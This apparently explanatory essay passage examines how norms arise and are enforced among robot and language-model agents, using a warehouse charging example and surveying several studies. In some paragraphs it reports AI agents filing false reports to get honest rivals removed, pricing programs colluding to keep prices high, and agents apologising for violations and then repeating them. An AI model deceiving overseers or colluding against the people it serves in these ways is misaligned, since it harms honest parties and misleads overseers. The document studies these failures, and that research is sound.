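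An established convention can also change quickly. In a run described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents in a population of 24 completely overturned a convention in 162 meetings, or about 13 or 14 per agent. The run was chosen as an illustration because the change succeeded, so it does not show how often six would be enough. Committed robots that move around may need even less support. In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, a moving minority eventually converted everybody in most of the settings tested, and movement sped up the change more than any other factor. A faulty software update to a small part of one maker's fleet could therefore accidentally change the side on which robots pass.

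### Agents that learn what to punish

Some designers have tried to build agents that learn norms from one another. In 2023 Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues let simulated agents see every punishment in their group, but not one another's rewards or internal workings. Each agent learned from this public record to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Norms emerged, and under some conditions helped the agents reach results that benefited everyone.

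This design would partly suit the warehouse, because even if makers refuse to share their software, they could probably agree to a public log of penalties at the charging points. A new robot could learn from the log that others penalise staying beyond 80 per cent. But the agents learn to punish whatever the group punishes. As Boyd and Richerson showed, punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, so someone would still have to check that the norm was useful.

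Raphael Köster and colleagues reported in 2022 that a pointless rule can help agents learn a useful one. Their agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect later, so the agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They got better at avoiding it when eating it was taboo and other agents could punish those who did. They did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the extra rule gave them more practice at recognising and punishing violators.

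The result is useful because newcomers have few punishments to learn from when a norm works well. But the agents earned a reward for punishing violators, so the experiment did not test whether they would punish when doing so left them worse off. A pointless rule also remains a burden after everyone has learned to enforce the useful one. The warehouse manager might get the same benefit from drills in which a test robot overstays at a charger and the others practise reporting it.

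### Sanctions among language-model agents

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about punishment, but they may not use it well. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave groups of seven agents 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. The agents could then contribute tokens to a pool, which grew by 60 per cent and was shared equally. In a group of seven, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its owner. In the group with sanctions, members could also spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

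| | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% |

In the earlier experiment on which this one was based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and about 93 per cent of them were in the group with sanctions by the end. Llama's figures look similar, but the people punished more often than they rewarded, whereas the most cooperative models gave almost only rewards. Rewards are sanctions too, but a population that rarely punishes may have little defence against a newcomer that benefits from the pool and contributes nothing.

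Another study, Teo's (2026) *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters in a similar game with groups of four. The option to punish did not raise contributions at any model size, whereas it raised people's by about 12 tokens. Without punishment, people's contributions fell over the rounds while the models' stayed level or rose, so there was less free riding for punishment to correct. But the models also seem to have responded little to what their partners did. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures may not hold for newer ones.

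Agents that design their own rules may not think of punishing one another. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules to adopt. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation would carry out. None proposed that an agent give up some of its own wealth to reduce another's. Relying on an overseer may be sensible when one is available, because it avoids the problem of who bears the burden of punishing, but it would not work for robots that have no overseer.

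Letting agents report violations to an authority can go badly wrong, even though it seems to combine the advantages of both. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that advertised products, ran rival chatbot services or fished a shared lake. Half of the agents in each population were "bad". Some had instructions to win at all costs, and others had only been trained on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Any agent could report another, and at first the accused was removed immediately after every report.

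The badly trained agents filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had taught them to. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a fishing agent gains most from removing competitors that overfish, while an advertiser gains from removing any competitor.

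Robots competing for chargers have something in common with both. A robot's maker gains if an overstaying robot has to leave, but also if an honest rival gets banned. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a reliability score based on its record of reports, and made the penalty grow each time it misbehaved. Their best version removed half as many good agents as the simple version while removing the same proportion of bad ones. The warehouse could do better still by checking each report against the charger's own meter, a record that advertisers and chatbots do not have.

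### Preventing instead of punishing

A charging point could cut the power at 80 per cent whenever another robot is waiting, so the robots would need neither sanctions nor a motive to comply. Mellema and colleagues call a rule *regimented* if its designers have made violations impossible, as when a school puts up barriers where parents should not park.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) finds that prevention works better than punishment, and cites similar results from other studies. In a marketplace of 18 agents, for instance, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints. But prevention requires the system to recognise a violation before it happens. A meter can detect when a battery reaches 80 per cent, but it cannot check whether a robot that reports an urgent delivery has one.

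Changing the arrangement can also remove a problem that neither an announcement nor a fine would solve easily. If robots get chargers on a first-come, first-served basis, each maker has a reason to build faster robots, even though faster robots do not increase the number of chargers. Anagnou and Salge describe a similar race among trading firms. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The fastest firm gained, but the opportunities the firms were competing for did not grow. Economists have proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, so that tiny differences in speed no longer matter. Letting robots book charging times would have the same effect.

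Sanctions can also help agents cooperate at others' expense. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs settled on various prices. If the makers' robots bid for charging times, they might learn to keep their bids low and punish any robot that bid more. The robots would be following a norm, and the owner of the chargers would lose money.

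### Are good outcomes enough?

A designer can't tell from a record of good behaviour what would end it, and the likely failures depend on what keeps the behaviour up. Someone who only has to run the warehouse this week could still reasonably say the cause doesn't matter, as long as the robots pass smoothly, share the chargers and don't drop boxes.

| What changes | Passing in aisles | Sharing chargers | Gripping boxes |
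|---|---|---|---|
| A new maker's robots arrive, used to keeping left | Blocked aisles until they learn the local side | They overstay unless the penalties apply to them | No effect on the others' grip |
| The meters that detect overstaying fail | No effect | Overstaying returns | No effect |
| A full battery becomes worth £1.50 instead of £1 | No effect | A 50p penalty is no longer enough | No effect |
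| Someone discovers a better method | Changes only if all switch together | Stays, if the penalties stay | Spreads from robot to robot |

The third row follows from the earlier figures. A maker with a quarter of the robots still bears 75p of the loss, so its gain from overstaying rises from 25p to 75p. If two of the makers merged, the merged company would own half of the robots and bear £1.50 of the loss. It would gain nothing by overstaying, even with the more valuable battery, so the manager could stop fining it. The manager could not learn either of these thresholds from a year of records showing perfect behaviour at the chargers.

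*Behavior is Not Enough* provides some experimental evidence that similar behaviour can be kept up in different ways. In its game, 12 agents, in groups of four, could contribute up to 10 units each over 20 rounds. In some versions, the researchers privately asked each agent what others usually contributed and what was acceptable, then added its answers to its later instructions. This raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. Letting agents choose partners by reputation identified low contributors but did little to change them; discussion changed them more. After the researchers disrupted the groups, the agents' expectations recovered faster than their contributions. A designer could therefore have wrongly concluded from contributions alone that the norm had gone, or from expectations alone that the groups had fully recovered.

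The objection is strongest where the designer can prevent violations outright or rule out any change in the partners, the monitoring and the payoffs. Finding out why a behaviour lasts also takes work, which may not be worthwhile if the behaviour's failure would do little harm. One way to test for precedent in language-model agents is to edit their memories of what others did. Anagnou and Salge suggest another test, in which researchers restore a system from its logs and run it again without the means by which agents reward or punish one another. They add that researchers should measure what agents do rather than what they say, because an agent may apologise for a violation and then repeat it.

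The warehouse manager could switch off the charging penalties in a simulation and count how many robots stay on the charger past 80 per cent. The simulation would have to reproduce a busy afternoon. On a quiet night no robot is waiting, so a robot that stays until its battery is full does no harm, and the manager would learn little about what it would do when others need the charger.
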